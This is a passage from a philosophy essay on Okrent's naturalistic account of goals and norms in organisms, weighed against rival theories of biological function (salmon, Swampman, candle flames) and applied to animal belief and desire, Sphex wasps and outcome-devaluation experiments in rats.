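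| A salmon that spawns and dies | Its reproductive organs work as they should | They have a function only in a system larger than the fish | Spawning is wrong if the goal is survival, right if it is reproduction |
| Swampman, a molecular duplicate with no history | He has no functions, so nothing in him can malfunction | His parts have functions at once | He stands under norms at once |

Malformed hearts are a difficult case for the organisational account. If a baby's heart has never pumped properly, we can't tell what it should do by examining how this baby stays alive. Mossio and colleagues therefore judge it against a class of systems in which hearts do pump. But they classify systems by how they maintain themselves, so it is unclear why this baby belongs with people who have healthy hearts rather than in a class of its own. On the selected-effects account, the baby's heart should pump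 because it descends from hearts that pumped.

Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, considers a goat that is born with two legs and manages to live. By the standard of selection, the goat is defective, since goats are supposed to have four. If the only standard is that an animal's parts keep it alive, whatever form it takes, the goat is no more defective than any other. Cuciniello places the organisational account closer to the second view, which seems right about a goat that gets around well on two legs, though most of us would still say that something had gone wrong before it was born.

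Kiwis have tiny wings hidden under their feathers. If a trait keeps the function that ancient selection gave it, every kiwi's wings are malfunctioning. Peter Godfrey-Smith avoided this result in 1994 by counting only recent selection, but then whether a trait has a function depends on how recent the selection must be. Mossio and colleagues can simply say that the wings once had a function and no longer do.

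They do worse with Pacific salmon, which stop feeding on their way upstream and die soon after they spawn. Eggs and sperm do nothing to maintain the fish that makes them, and Mossio and colleagues accept that reproductive traits have no function with respect to the individual. They suggest that individuals belong to larger self-maintaining systems, such as a line of salmon that lasts for many generations, and that eggs have a function in those systems. In 2009 they admitted that nobody had yet worked out a theory of such systems. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno returned to the problem in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (2011). Critics have replied that an account which traces functions through past generations is no longer an alternative to the historical one.

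For Okrent, the salmon raises the question of what perpetuates itself. If it is the individual fish, then swimming upstream to spawn is the worst thing the fish ever does. If it is the pattern the fish shares with its offspring, then spawning is right, but it is hard to see why it counts as success *for this fish*. The formula in *Rational Animals* allows reproduction to be the intrinsic goal. This gives the right answer but doesn't explain why a need to perpetuate one's own existence should include producing offspring.

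Donald Davidson introduced Swampman in his 1987 essay "Knowing One's Own Mind". Lightning destroys Davidson's body in a swamp, and at the same moment, by coincidence, a dead tree turns into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, goes to Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy. Davidson thought Swampman would mean nothing by his words, since he had never learned them. Swampman's heart has no ancestors, so on the selected-effects account it isn't supposed to pump blood, although he will die if it stops. Millikan had already accepted a similar conclusion in 1984, when she imagined an accidental double who has no beliefs because its history is wrong.

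Many people find this hard to believe, and it is the best argument for a standard that looks only at the present. But suppose Davidson had a leaky heart valve, so Swampman has one too. It seems natural to say that Swampman's valve is faulty. If we look only at the present, we can say that a tighter valve would help him live longer, but so might a second heart, and he isn't faulty for lacking one. To call the leak a fault, we have to treat him as a human being, and he has no human ancestors. Okrent's formula also refers to types of organic agent, so Okrent would have to sort agents into types by how they live, whatever their descent.

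### The candle and the hurricane

Garson's main objection is that self-perpetuation doesn't bring norms with it at all. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. For Okrent, an organism is a system whose parts interact so that the whole tends to perpetuate itself, and which, within limits, changes its behaviour with its surroundings in ways that keep it going.
2. Okrent holds that any such system stands under a norm, because some of what it does leads to its continuing and some to its ending.
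3. Candle flames and hurricanes are systems of this kind.
4. There is no right or wrong way for a flame or a hurricane to act.
5. So being a system of this kind is not enough to stand under a norm.

The conclusion follows, so Okrent must reject one of the premises or revise his definition.

The claim that flames and hurricanes qualify is stronger than it may look. A candle flame keeps the temperature high enough for burning, turns solid wax into flammable vapour, and creates an air current that brings in oxygen and removes combustion products. Garson adds that a flame changes and keeps burning when blown on gently. It is also literally a pattern of chemical reactions. A hurricane is not a chemical pattern, but it maintains itself in a similar way. Moist air rises from a warm sea and releases heat as its vapour condenses, and the rising air draws in more moist air from below.

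One could deny the fourth premise and say that the flame is subject to a norm. Mossio and colleagues, whom Garson credits with pointing out the problem of flames, seem committed to this. They hold that closure is enough by itself to ground norms, and a flame is one of their examples of closure. Their requirement of differentiation explains why no *part* of a flame has a function. The substances in a flame all contribute to a single pattern, so we can't tell their contributions apart, as we can with a heart and a liver. But this doesn't answer Garson's objection, which was about the flame as a whole.

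Differentiation is too permissive even as a test for functions. Critics give the example of panic disorder, in which fear makes the heart race, the sufferer takes the racing heart as a sign of danger, and this produces more fear. The parts of this loop differ and each helps to keep the others going, but nobody thinks the racing heart is supposed to sustain the panic.

### Closure, regulation and reproduction

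Later versions of the organisational account use a stricter idea of closure that Matteo Mossio and Maël Montévil developed. A constraint is something that acts on a process but stays the same while the process runs. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction without being used up. Cuciniello explains that a set of constraints has closure when each depends on at least one other in the set and at least one other depends on it. A cell's enzymes control the reactions that build its membrane, and the membrane keeps in the materials from which the cell makes more enzymes.

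If A influences B and B influences A, there is feedback. *The Triadic Principle of Biology* (2026) points out that closure also requires A and B to build and maintain, together, the constraints that allow them to work. Earlier theories of closure were too loose in this respect. According to *A Tale of Two Principles*, neither Francisco Varela's version nor Robert Rosen's clearly distinguishes the self-production of living things from a candle flame or the water cycle.

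On the stricter definition, the flame arguably doesn't qualify. The wick and the solid wax guide the burning, but the flame uses them up and doesn't make them. The hurricane doesn't make the warm sea either. The current of air around the flame might count, since it both shapes the burning and results from it, but that is only one loop, while a cell has a whole network of them. So closure of constraints allows Okrent to exclude flames, but it makes his definition of life more complicated and doesn't explain why constraints should make the difference. If a simple loop generates no norms, it isn't obvious that hundreds of interlocking loops will.

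Regulation distinguishes a bacterium from a flame more clearly. A draught bends a flame because moving air pushes on hot gas, but no part of the flame detects the draught and adjusts another part in response. A bacterium has receptors on its surface that respond to chemicals outside, and their state affects the motors that turn its flagella, the long filaments with which it swims. Cuciniello describes regulatory constraints as parts that the system sustains, but whose activity is relatively independent of how the system produces them, and which modify how other parts work when conditions change.

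Parts like these make mistakes possible. The bacterium *E. coli* will swim toward methyl-aspartate, which it can't use, because the substance resembles one of its nutrients and its receptors respond as they would to food. A flame can't make this kind of mistake, because nothing in it responds to a sign of fuel as opposed to fuel itself. A heating system with a thermostat can also respond wrongly, but it doesn't make its own parts, so a definition that requires both closure and regulation would exclude it along with the flame.

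Regulation can change an organism so much that it becomes unclear what is perpetuating itself. An organism constantly replaces its matter, so what persists can't be a particular collection of molecules. Cuciniello argues that we can identify it with the relations among constraints, as long as those relations stay the same. This account of purpose is scientifically respectable but narrow, because it makes an organism's only goal to keep its physiology as it is. It therefore excludes a tadpole's transformation into a frog. We can include the tadpole if we let regulation transform the organisation as well as protect it, but Cuciniello doubts that the account then still explains purpose in purely natural terms.

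Reproduction helps least in explaining where the standard comes from. Flames also multiply, since one candle can light another, although the second flame doesn't inherit any peculiarity of the first. We could require inheritance, but inherited differences lead to natural selection, and the standard would then start to look like Millikan's. Mules also rarely reproduce, yet they are as alive as horses and can starve too.

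### Why Okrent can't appeal to observers

According to Garson, the usual solution is to say that whether a system has goals depends on us. He reads Ernest Nagel as ending up with this kind of view, and the biologist Dan McShea has suggested that goal-directedness depends on what we know. Lions would then have goals and flames would not because it is useful to describe lions that way.

*With Kant, Beyond Kant* explains that Kant treated the purposiveness of living things as a norm for how we investigate them. Cooper (2017), in *Two directions for teleology*, identifies a similar modern view in Tim Lewens, who holds that talk of design guides research into causes but need not be true. In Robert Cummins's 1975 theory, as Cooper describes it, function also depends on the observer, because a part's function is what it contributes to a capacity of the system that interests us.

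Okrent can't say that the lion has a goal only because biologists, given their interests, find it useful to describe her as having one. On his view, biologists have interests because they are living things with goals of their own. If those goals also existed only because someone found it useful to describe biologists as having them, there would have to be further observers, whose interests would need the same explanation. The explanation would either go on forever or come back to the biologists it started from.

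The circle arises because Okrent wants to explain human interests in terms of goals. Someone who explains them differently, for example by the causal roles of brain states, can consistently hold that a lion's goals depend on the observer. Okrent can also give observers a smaller role. Our interests may determine whether we study a cell, a lion or a pride, but whether eating keeps the lion alive doesn't depend on them.

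### A condition or a norm

Even if closure and regulation together distinguish living things from flames, it doesn't follow that living things are subject to norms. A lion will die if she doesn't eat, just as a candle will go out if it gets no oxygen. Each must meet a condition in order to continue. To conclude that the lion *should* eat, we seem to need the further premise that she should continue, and no amount of information about her enzymes gives us that premise.

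Closure makes no difference to this. If A and B are each necessary for the other, both will disappear if either fails, but this is still only a causal fact. Cuciniello defends much of the organisational account, but calls its view of normativity "still contentious" and sets out to defend its account of teleology without that view.

Some defenders state the missing premise explicitly. In a 2015 article on disease, Saborido and Moreno write that the very fact of life implies norms that "instantiate objective values". If this means that every organism's survival is good, the claim is hard to believe about tapeworms, and biology could not establish it.

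Okrent has a better reply, because he doesn't need so strong a "should". A biological norm is a standard of success *for that organism*. We can say that hooking onto the gut wall is right for a tapeworm and still take medicine to kill it, because the tapeworm's survival doesn't have to be good from any other point of view.

He still has to explain why the standard should be survival, when a lion's activity has other regular results, such as warming the air around her and, eventually, her death. She is alive to hunt today partly because she fed herself last week, but not because she warmed the air. Her survival results from her activity and also explains why there is any activity. This is Wright's loop again, and it makes survival the standard without anyone having to choose it.

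The flame has a loop of the same shape, however, so the reply works only together with the point about mistakes. We can reasonably speak of success and failure because an organism's responses can fail to do what they are for. But a bacterium that has just divided may not yet have found any food with its receptors. When we say the receptors are for finding food, we rely on what they do for bacteria of its kind, and biologists usually sort organisms into kinds by descent. Okrent may therefore need some history after all. He could use it to settle what kind of life an organism leads, and still hold that the organism succeeds or fails by the needs of that life, not by what selection once favoured.

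Someone with Rey's suspicion of norms could accept all this and regard "should" as a colourful way of saying "would keep it alive". Okrent's answer depends on his claim that organisms do things because they should, which has its own critics. DiFrisco and Gawne, whom Cuciniello discusses, argue that what looks like control by a whole organism is always control by particular parts, such as neurons or genes. Potter and Mitchell add that the mutual dependence of an organism's parts isn't enough to make it an agent. Cuciniello replies that, on the organisational account, the whole is the network of relations among the parts, not a separate cause acting on them, and what each part can do depends on its place in that network.

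If Cuciniello is right, we can say "the bacterium swam left because that was the right way to go" and also give a complete account of its receptors and motors. The first explanation adds that bacteria of this kind maintain their receptors and motors by swimming toward food, which we would not learn by tracing the signal from receptor to motor.

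## How goal-directed animals come to have beliefs and desires

The bacterium *E. coli* swims toward methyl-aspartate, a chemical it can't use. It can't learn from this mistake, so it will swim toward the chemical again however often it finds nothing to eat. Okrent thinks that a lion differs from a bacterium largely in what it can do about its mistakes, and that animals have beliefs and desires once they can correct mistakes in a certain way.

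### Learning from mistakes

Bacteria and plants adjust their behavior to their surroundings, but they inherit their way of adjusting. A seedling on a dark shelf grows toward the nearest lamp, even if the lamp is too weak to keep it alive. The seedling can't improve the way it responds, but its lineage can, because seedlings that respond better leave more offspring.

Some philosophers doubt that there is any agency at this level. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of a book by Okasha argues that calling a cactus's spines its strategy for surviving is a metaphor, because a cactus has no psychology with which to reason about means and ends. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), James DiFrisco objects more broadly that agency is a psychological concept, and that applying it to all of life risks crediting every organism with a hidden self-awareness.

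Okrent agrees that cacti don't reason, but he denies that acting for a goal requires reasoning. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, offers him some support by observing that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it difficult to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. This suggests that we shouldn't rule out plants as agents just because they don't resemble us, though it doesn't prove that they are agents.

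Animals that learn by reward can replace a bad response within their own lifetimes. They repeat what has led to something good and give up what has led to something bad, which psychologists call operant conditioning. A chick that pecks at both gravel and seeds soon pecks mostly at seeds. But an animal has to make a mistake to learn from it, and some mistakes are fatal. According to Garson, Okrent adds that such animals can learn the wrong lesson. If the chick finds seeds under red leaves a few times, it may keep turning over red leaves, although their colour has nothing to do with the seeds.

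More experience will usually correct the chick's habit. In *Building an Instrumentally Rational Agent*, Okrent accepts that this is correction "in a sense", but argues that some animals can also correct what they have learned in a different way. These animals are instrumentally rational, meaning that they do what would serve their goals if the world were as they take it to be. They can infer what things are like and what would probably happen if they acted differently.

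Suppose that a fox has learned to find hens in a certain yard, and one night it hears a dog barking there. It has never met a dog in this yard, but it stays away, because it combines what it knows about dogs with what it knows about the yard. If it could learn about the yard only by reward and punishment there, it would have to go in and be chased. (A sceptic could reply that barking simply frightens the fox wherever it hears it. We would need experiments to decide between these explanations.)

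Okrent's examples of instrumentally rational animals include New Caledonian crows, primates, dogs, cats, whales and dolphins. He says that they mark the threshold of "genuine responsiveness to norms". He also thinks that bacteria do some things because they should, but the difference seems to be that these animals' own view of their situation explains what they do. In *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, he says that there is a reason for an agent to do something if it would help the agent reach a goal in its actual surroundings. The agent has a reason *of its own* if it would help in the surroundings as the agent perceives them. If a fox hears barking from a yard, but the sound comes from a radio and there is no dog, there is a reason for the fox to go in, but it has a reason of its own to stay out.

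### Darwinian, Skinnerian and Popperian creatures

Garson remarks that Okrent's sequence mirrors one of Daniel Dennett's. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) imagines a tower in which each storey houses creatures with a better way of generating and testing possible actions. Darwinian creatures live on the ground floor, and their designs vary blindly and survive only if they work. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, live above them. They try out various actions and repeat the ones that their built-in reinforcers favour. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, can reject a stupid action without trying it, an ability that Popper said "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead".

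Dennett's and Okrent's sequences have the same order, and in both, each new ability makes up for the same weakness in the one before. But Dennett asks how a creature manages to choose well, and answers that a Popperian creature must have an inner environment that contains a good deal of information about the outer one. He warns that this inner environment can't be a replica of the world, since a little stove in your head would then have to burn a little finger. Okrent starts from the animal's success in what it does, and holds that its inner states get their content from their part in that success. The two accounts are compatible, but Okrent's explains much less about how a brain chooses.

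Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, calls his categories of creatures caricatures and doesn't expect real animals to fit them neatly. One animal he discusses, the rat, falls between Skinnerian and Popperian creatures. A rat that becomes ill just once after eating something will avoid food with that smell, which psychologists call the Garcia effect. The rat then has less need to risk its life repeatedly, which gives it some of the advantage of a Popperian creature. But it relies so mindlessly on the smell that it is easy to trick, and Dennett describes its mechanism as a simple substitute for a model of the world.

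Cases like this are more awkward for Okrent than for Dennett, because Okrent speaks of a threshold. The rat corrects itself much faster than a chick that has to peck at gravel many times, but it doesn't seem to infer anything. Okrent could sensibly say instead that animals have beliefs and desires to different degrees, but then genuine responsiveness to norms would have no definite starting point.

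### When an action is instrumentally rational

Okrent's test for having beliefs and desires is whether an agent responds flexibly to new conditions and treats its mistakes as mistakes by correcting them. The agent's goal may even be specific to one occasion. According to the review of *Rational Animals* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okrent also holds that we use rational explanation only for an agent that is "very good at achieving its goals in very many situations".

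We can't apply this test by watching an animal succeed once. Dennett points out that a child could study a weaverbird and make an identical nest by the same steps. A film of the two might persuade us they were thinking alike, but they would probably behave quite differently if something unusual got in their way. He also describes an experiment in which Wilsson played recordings of running water to beavers, which plastered the loudspeakers with mud. Plastering whatever sounds like running water is a good way to mend a dam, but these beavers didn't adjust when the sound came from somewhere else.

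Okrent's example of nonrational behaviour is the digger wasp *Sphex*. In the usual story, the wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to inspect the burrow. If an experimenter moves the cricket a little meanwhile, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. She repeats this for as long as the experimenter keeps moving the cricket. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces the observation to Henri Fabre in 1879 and argues that the evidence is much less clear than the story. If real wasps sometimes stop repeating the inspection, that doesn't count against Okrent's test, but we would have less reason to classify their behaviour as nonrational.

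His contrasting example is the plover, a bird that nests on the ground and lures predators away by dragging a wing as if it were broken. This display could be as rigid as the wasp's routine. We would have better evidence that the plover is rational if she checked whether a fox was following, and moved closer or tried another direction when it wasn't.

It is harder to say what it means to treat a mistake *as a mistake*. A thermostat corrects the temperature without recognising that anything has gone wrong. Suppose a lion stalks a rock that she has taken for a calf. When she gets close, she sniffs it, ignores it from then on, and looks for the calf elsewhere. Her goal is the same, but she no longer takes the rock for a calf, and she now treats it differently in whatever else she does. This seems to be enough for Okrent's purposes, and it doesn't require her to think "I was wrong".

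In *Making Sense of Animals*, Hurley argues that philosophers overintellectualise the mind when they hold that an agent can't have reasons without concepts, or even without language. She says this view treats reasons as primarily reasons for belief, when reasons for action are more basic. She emphasises how animals try, err and try again, and suggests that they may have "islands of practical rationality". An animal could then be flexible about finding food but rigid about building dams. This suggestion fits what we know of animals better than requiring them to do well in very many situations, because it lets us consider one activity at a time.

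### What the lion believes and wants

According to the same review of *Rational Animals*, Okrent gives a rule for each kind of state:

- *The content of a desire is the goal that we cite the desire to explain.*
- *The content of a belief is the condition under which the action would succeed in reaching that goal.*

The lion's choice between crouching and circling makes sense because of her scent. An upwind buffalo can't smell her, so high grass is enough to hide her, but a downwind buffalo will smell her wherever she crouches. (Nothing depends on whether real lions pay attention to the wind.)

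| Where the buffalo is | Where she takes it to be | What she does | What is likely to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upwind | Upwind | Crouches in high grass | It doesn't notice her |
| Upwind | Downwind | Circles | She loses time and it may see her |
| Downwind | Downwind | Circles | She may get around it before it smells her |
| Downwind | Upwind | Crouches in high grass | It smells her and runs |

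Okrent thinks that an animal hunting a buffalo perceives the buffalo's position only as it bears on the hunt, so it makes no difference to the animal whether the buffalo is to the north or the south. He calls what the animal perceives "affordances", J. J. Gibson's word for the opportunities for action that an animal's surroundings offer it.

The last row is a case of misperception. Perhaps the air swirls around a boulder, and she feels a breeze coming from the buffalo's direction although the wind is blowing toward it. She is crouching in order to eat the buffalo, so she wants to eat it, even though it gets away. Crouching would have helped if the buffalo had been upwind, so she took it to be upwind, and she was wrong.

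One could object that she may have known the buffalo was downwind and stayed where she was because she wanted it to smell her and leave. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, explains why such alternatives are always available. We can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa.

Okrent can answer this better than most, because he doesn't have to work out the lion's goal from this one episode. His formula identifies her goal from how lions live and the stage of life she has reached. Driving buffalo away doesn't keep hungry lions alive, so that is unlikely to be her goal. Once we know her goal, we can work out what she believes. This approach is less helpful when a goal is peculiar to one occasion, because we can then infer much less from how lions usually live. Unfortunately, Okrent treats such goals as a mark of rational animals,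 which on his account are the only animals that have beliefs.

### Which conditions count

Taken literally, the rule for beliefs gives the lion far too many of them. Her crouching will succeed only if the ground doesn't collapse and no other lion startles the buffalo, but it would be strange to say she believes all this. Okrent's discussion of perception suggests a way to limit these beliefs. The lion perceives the features of her situation that make a difference to how she should hunt, and she moves differently when they seem different. Her behavior doesn't vary with whether the ground is about to collapse, so we can leave the ground out of her beliefs.

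A different problem arises if the content of an animal's belief is simply the condition under which its action would succeed. A frightened deer hears a rustle and runs to avoid being eaten. It is most certain to avoid being eaten if there is no predator, so on this view the deer believes that there is no predator, which is absurd. Okrent's talk contains the better formulation that an agent has a reason to do what would *help* it reach its goal. Running helps the deer only if something is chasing it or about to, so this is what the deer believes.

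Okrent says that agents mostly succeed, so their perceptions must be mostly accurate. But suppose a deer runs from twenty harmless rustles for every predator. It is wrong about predators most of the time, and it survives partly because it is so easily frightened. Okrent could reply that most of the deer's perceptions are still accurate, because it is right about the trees, the ground and the gaps it runs through. This is plausible, but it means that an animal can be systematically wrong about something that matters a great deal to it.

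Tyler Burge thinks that accuracy and biological success are different in kind. According to Vicente's *Burge on representation and biological function*, he holds that the function of accurate representation can't be reduced to any biological function. Vicente finds Burge's arguments for this unconvincing. The deer example doesn't settle the matter either, because we can still describe the deer's false alarms by saying when running would have helped. But it does show that we can't measure how accurate an animal's perceptions are just by how well it survives.

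### Meat, poison and Tuesday

A lion that eats a poisoned lump of meat wants it as meat, not as poison, because eating meat is part of how lions live and eating poison is not. We can therefore explain why the lion eats the lump by saying that it is meat, but not by saying that it is poison.

If an animal eats a lump of meat that turns out to be deadly, whether she has made a mistake about it depends on her goal. If her goal was to eat meat, she succeeded, and she was right to take the lump for meat. If her goal was to nourish herself, she failed, and she must have wrongly taken the lump to be nourishing. Okrent ties the content of a desire to the immediate goal and says that she perceives the lump as meat, which it is. On this view, she can get what she wants, believe nothing false, and still die from eating it. That seems right, since animals are sometimes harmed by dangers they had no beliefs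 about.

The rule doesn't determine whether she wants the lump as meat, as food or as something to chew and swallow, because each description fits how she lives. According to the review, Okrent holds that mental contents would be much vaguer without language, as they are in other species. Dennett recalls a cartoon in which one hippopotamus tells another that it keeps thinking it's Tuesday, which is funny because no hippopotamus could think that. Okrent's rule helps explain why, since nothing a hippopotamus does would succeed or fail because of the day of the week.

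The content of an animal's mental state can be precise even when it is hard to put into English. A lion may respond to slight differences in how buffalo walk, and choose to chase the ones that are likely to tire. We have no word for exactly the buffalo she picks out, but she may pick them out more precisely than we could. Her contents are better described as coarse where she has no use for a distinction, such as the one between meat and muscle tissue. She has a great deal of use for the difference between a buffalo that is limping and one that isn't.

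### The tennis return and the dance

The review's most interesting objection concerns skilled action. A tennis player returns a ball with a combination of speed and angle she has never met before. She adapts her movements to it and acts for a goal, so she appears to meet Okrent's criteria for rational action. Yet the reviewer describes the return as a quick bodily response that doesn't rely on any inference about her situation or her opponent's mind. Dance partners also adjust to each other continuously without inferring each other's next step from beliefs and desires.

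This argument combines an objection about what the player *has* with one about what she *attributes* to somebody else. The dance is mainly a problem about attribution. Okrent claims in his book that if an agent's action can succeed only when another agent is in a particular mental state, we must assume the first agent inferred that state from the other's behaviour. This is hard to believe even of his own dog, who drops a toy at his feet and nuzzles him until he throws it. The nuzzling works only if Okrent is willing to play, but the dog may simply have learned how people look when they are about to throw something. Similarly, a dancer can follow her partner's weight without any theory of his intentions.

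Okrent could give up this claim without changing his rules for content. The dog can want to play and believe that nuzzling will lead to a game without having any beliefs about what Okrent believes or wants. In the talk, Okrent says that the dog has its reasons whether or not it can ascribe them to itself, so it would be odd to insist that the dog must ascribe reasons to others.

The tennis return is harder because it is doubtful whether the player herself needs a belief. One reply is that Okrent uses "belief" and "desire" more liberally than many philosophers do, as the reviewer acknowledges. Suppose that her opponent prepares to hit the ball hard and then taps it just over the net, when the player has already moved back. Moving back would have helped if the shot had been long, so she mistakenly took it to be long. We have explained her movement in the same way as the lion's crouching, without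 supposing that she said anything to herself or had time to draw a conclusion.

But this reply's rule for content would also work for the bacterium. Swimming toward methyl-aspartate would have helped *E. coli* if the chemical had been food, so we could say that the bacterium took it to be food. Okrent therefore has to rely on his criteria, not on the rule for content, to deny that bacteria have beliefs. The player easily meets the criteria over her whole game, since she notices that she keeps misjudging these shots and stands closer to the net. It is much less clear that a single stroke meets them, because it is over before she can correct it.

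One could say that a tennis player's beliefs and desires belong to the larger activity of playing the point. She wants to win it, believes that her opponent has a weak backhand, and decides to aim there, while her feet and wrist move as she has trained them to. This is a natural description of competitive tennis, and it agrees with Okrent's view that skilled engagement with a situation depends, in human beings, on having beliefs and desires. The reviewer isn't persuaded, and asks why we should privilege belief and desire when we also explain what people do by their skills, habits, emotions and roles.

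Burge could describe the stroke differently. In *Primitive agency and natural norms*, Burge (2009) recognises a kind of agency more basic than acting on beliefs and intentions. It is behaviour of the whole organism, as when an amoeba engulfs its food, and it can succeed or fail even if the organism represents nothing. According to a discussion of his *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge also sees a "cut in nature" between perception and mere sensitivity, such as an amoeba's response to light, even though anatomy and physiology reveal a continuum. Since he thinks an animal can perceive something without forming a belief about it, he could say that the player sees, rightly or wrongly, where the ball is going and acts on what she sees.

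If seeing the ball is enough to explain a tennis player's return, then perhaps seeing the buffalo is enough to explain the lion's crouching. Okrent moves easily between perception and belief because he explains the content of both in terms of what would make an action succeed. To show that the lion also has beliefs, he needs to point to something she does when the buffalo is out of sight, such as waiting at the water hole where she found it the day before.

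## Experiments on whether animals act for goals

A lion lying beside a deserted water hole may believe that buffalo will come there to drink, or she may lie there out of habit because she has often eaten nearby. Both explanations predict that she will keep lying there as long as the buffalo keep coming. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) argues that evolution fits an animal's behaviour to its usual surroundings, so the behaviour will look rational there whatever produces it. To find out what produces it, experimenters have to change the surroundings so that the usual behaviour no longer works.

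### The wasp at her burrow

Since the nineteenth century, experimenters have moved a digger wasp's prey while she inspects her burrow, to see whether she repeats the inspection when she returns. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story of *Sphex* and her endless inspections famous in cognitive science, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is purely mechanical. Keijzer traces their version to Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who retold the story in 1963. Wooldridge likely took it from a 1931 biology book, but he left out an American wasp, described in the same paragraph of that book, that behaved differently.

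Henri Fabre, who devised the test, got mixed results. He moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and each time she went back into her burrow without it. But in another colony of the same species, the first wasp he tested dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials, and her neighbours soon did the same. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested the American wasp on three different days, and she dragged her prey straight in after four, four and seven repetitions.

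Jane Brockmann published a much more systematic version in 1985. She tested 31 wasps, moving the prey to as many as fifteen places around the entrance. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all fifteen times, and ten stopped repeating it and dragged the prey in sooner. Five others gave up looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

The repetition may also be more useful than it looks. Walter Teschner noticed in 1959 that some digger wasps turn round inside the burrow so they can come out head first and pull the prey in after them. A wasp like this can't skip the visit unless she learns to turn round somewhere else. Brockmann thought the repetition almost certainly helps keep prey from getting stuck in the burrow.

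The wasps that broke the loop may have noticed that another inspection was pointless, but they would also have stopped if each inspection slightly weakened the urge to inspect again. Better evidence comes from a wasp that Teschner watched on a steep slope. Six times she brought her caterpillar up to the hole, turned round, and failed to grab it in time. On the seventh attempt she took it by the middle, dragged it above the hole, and braked it with her legs while she turned. This looks like a new solution, although it is one observation of one wasp.

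These results are a problem for Okrent's idea of a threshold, because some wasps meet it and others of the same species, given the same test, do not.

### A rat that no longer wants the food

In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed a better test, which psychologists call outcome devaluation. It has three stages:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
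2. Without the lever, the rat eats some of the pellets and the experimenter then makes it ill, so that it comes to dislike them.
3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces anything.

In Adams and Dickinson's 1981 experiments, rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of pellet and received a second kind whatever they did. Some rats fell ill after eating the earned pellets, and others after eating the free ones. When the rats could press the lever again, those that had learned to dislike the earned pellets pressed it less than the others.

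The third stage has to be run without food. If the lever still produced pellets, a rat could learn from pressing it that pressing now led to something nasty, and it would stop, as any animal that learns by reward and punishment would. These rats had never pressed the lever and received a pellet they disliked, so they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets are bad. The fox that stays out of the yard when it hears a dog is supposed to do the same, but the rat experiment rules out the simpler explanation that the animal had come to fear the lever itself, because illness never followed pressing.

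Psychologists call the rat's pressing a goal-directed action. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* defines such an action as one that draws on both knowledge of what the action causes and the value of the outcome. A habit is a response that a situation triggers regardless of what its outcome is now worth. This use of "goal-directed" is narrower than Okrent's. A rat that presses out of habit is still doing what such rats do to get food, so he can say that it presses for the sake of food. The test shows whether the rat's own view of the food helps to explain its pressing.

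How much a rat values a food can also differ from how much its body needs it. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for food pellets and then tested them when they were less hungry. The change had no detectable effect on how much they pressed unless they had eaten the pellets in that state before. A rat apparently has to learn that pellets are less attractive when it is less hungry before it will work less for them.

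This is slightly awkward for Okrent's formula, which explains what an animal does by the stage it has reached in its life. A rat that has just eaten is past the stage at which rats look for food, but it goes on pressing. Okrent can say that the rat still wants the pellets, and that this desire normally changes along with hunger but can change more slowly. That seems right, but it means we can't always infer an animal's desires from its needs.

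### When an action becomes a habit

Practice seems to make a rat's lever pressing depend less on whether it still wants the food. In 1982 Adams reported that rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever pressed less once they disliked the pellets, while rats that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as before. The usual interpretation is that overtraining turns a goal-directed action into a habit. If so, we can't permanently classify an animal, or even a kind of behaviour, as goal-directed, because the same rat may press the same lever for different reasons at different times.

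In a later experiment, reported in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi (2017) trained groups of ten or eleven rats for two, eight or sixteen days. Only the rats trained for eight days pressed less for devalued food. The usual interpretation, that rats keep pressing out of habit, fits the sixteen-day group, but the two-day group had had hardly any time to form a habit.

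The reward schedule also matters. On an interval schedule, the first press after a certain time earns food, so pressing faster makes little difference. On a ratio schedule, food arrives after a certain number of presses, so pressing faster earns more. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that goal-directed control of pressing appeared to grow with training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that worked for alcohol also stayed sensitive to its value. Even after at least a hundred sessions on a ratio schedule, they pressed the alcohol lever less if they had just been given alcohol than if they had been given sucrose. Individual rats varied, and some became less sensitive over time.

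The basic devaluation effect is better established than the effect of overtraining. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) reports it in mice that press a lever while a clamp holds their heads still. After limited training, the mice pressed less if they had just drunk the flavour they had been pressing for than if they had drunk another. The experimenters devalued the drink by giving the mice plenty of it, so the effect doesn't depend on illness.

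*The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* (2026), however, notes that recent studies have not consistently found stronger habits in people after more training. It measures habits by how much they slow people who must switch to a different response under time pressure.

A negative result is ambiguous. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that if the devaluation is too weak, experimenters will mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Someone who is full may still want another crisp. If she keeps pressing the button that delivers crisps, we can't conclude that she has stopped thinking about what it delivers.

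### A food cup that runs away

In 1990 Heyes and Dickinson proposed two criteria for explaining an animal's action by its beliefs and desires. In the summary given by *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, they are:

- *The belief criterion: the animal shows evidence of knowing how its behaviour is related to the outcome.*
- *The desire criterion: the animal shows evidence of wanting the outcome.*

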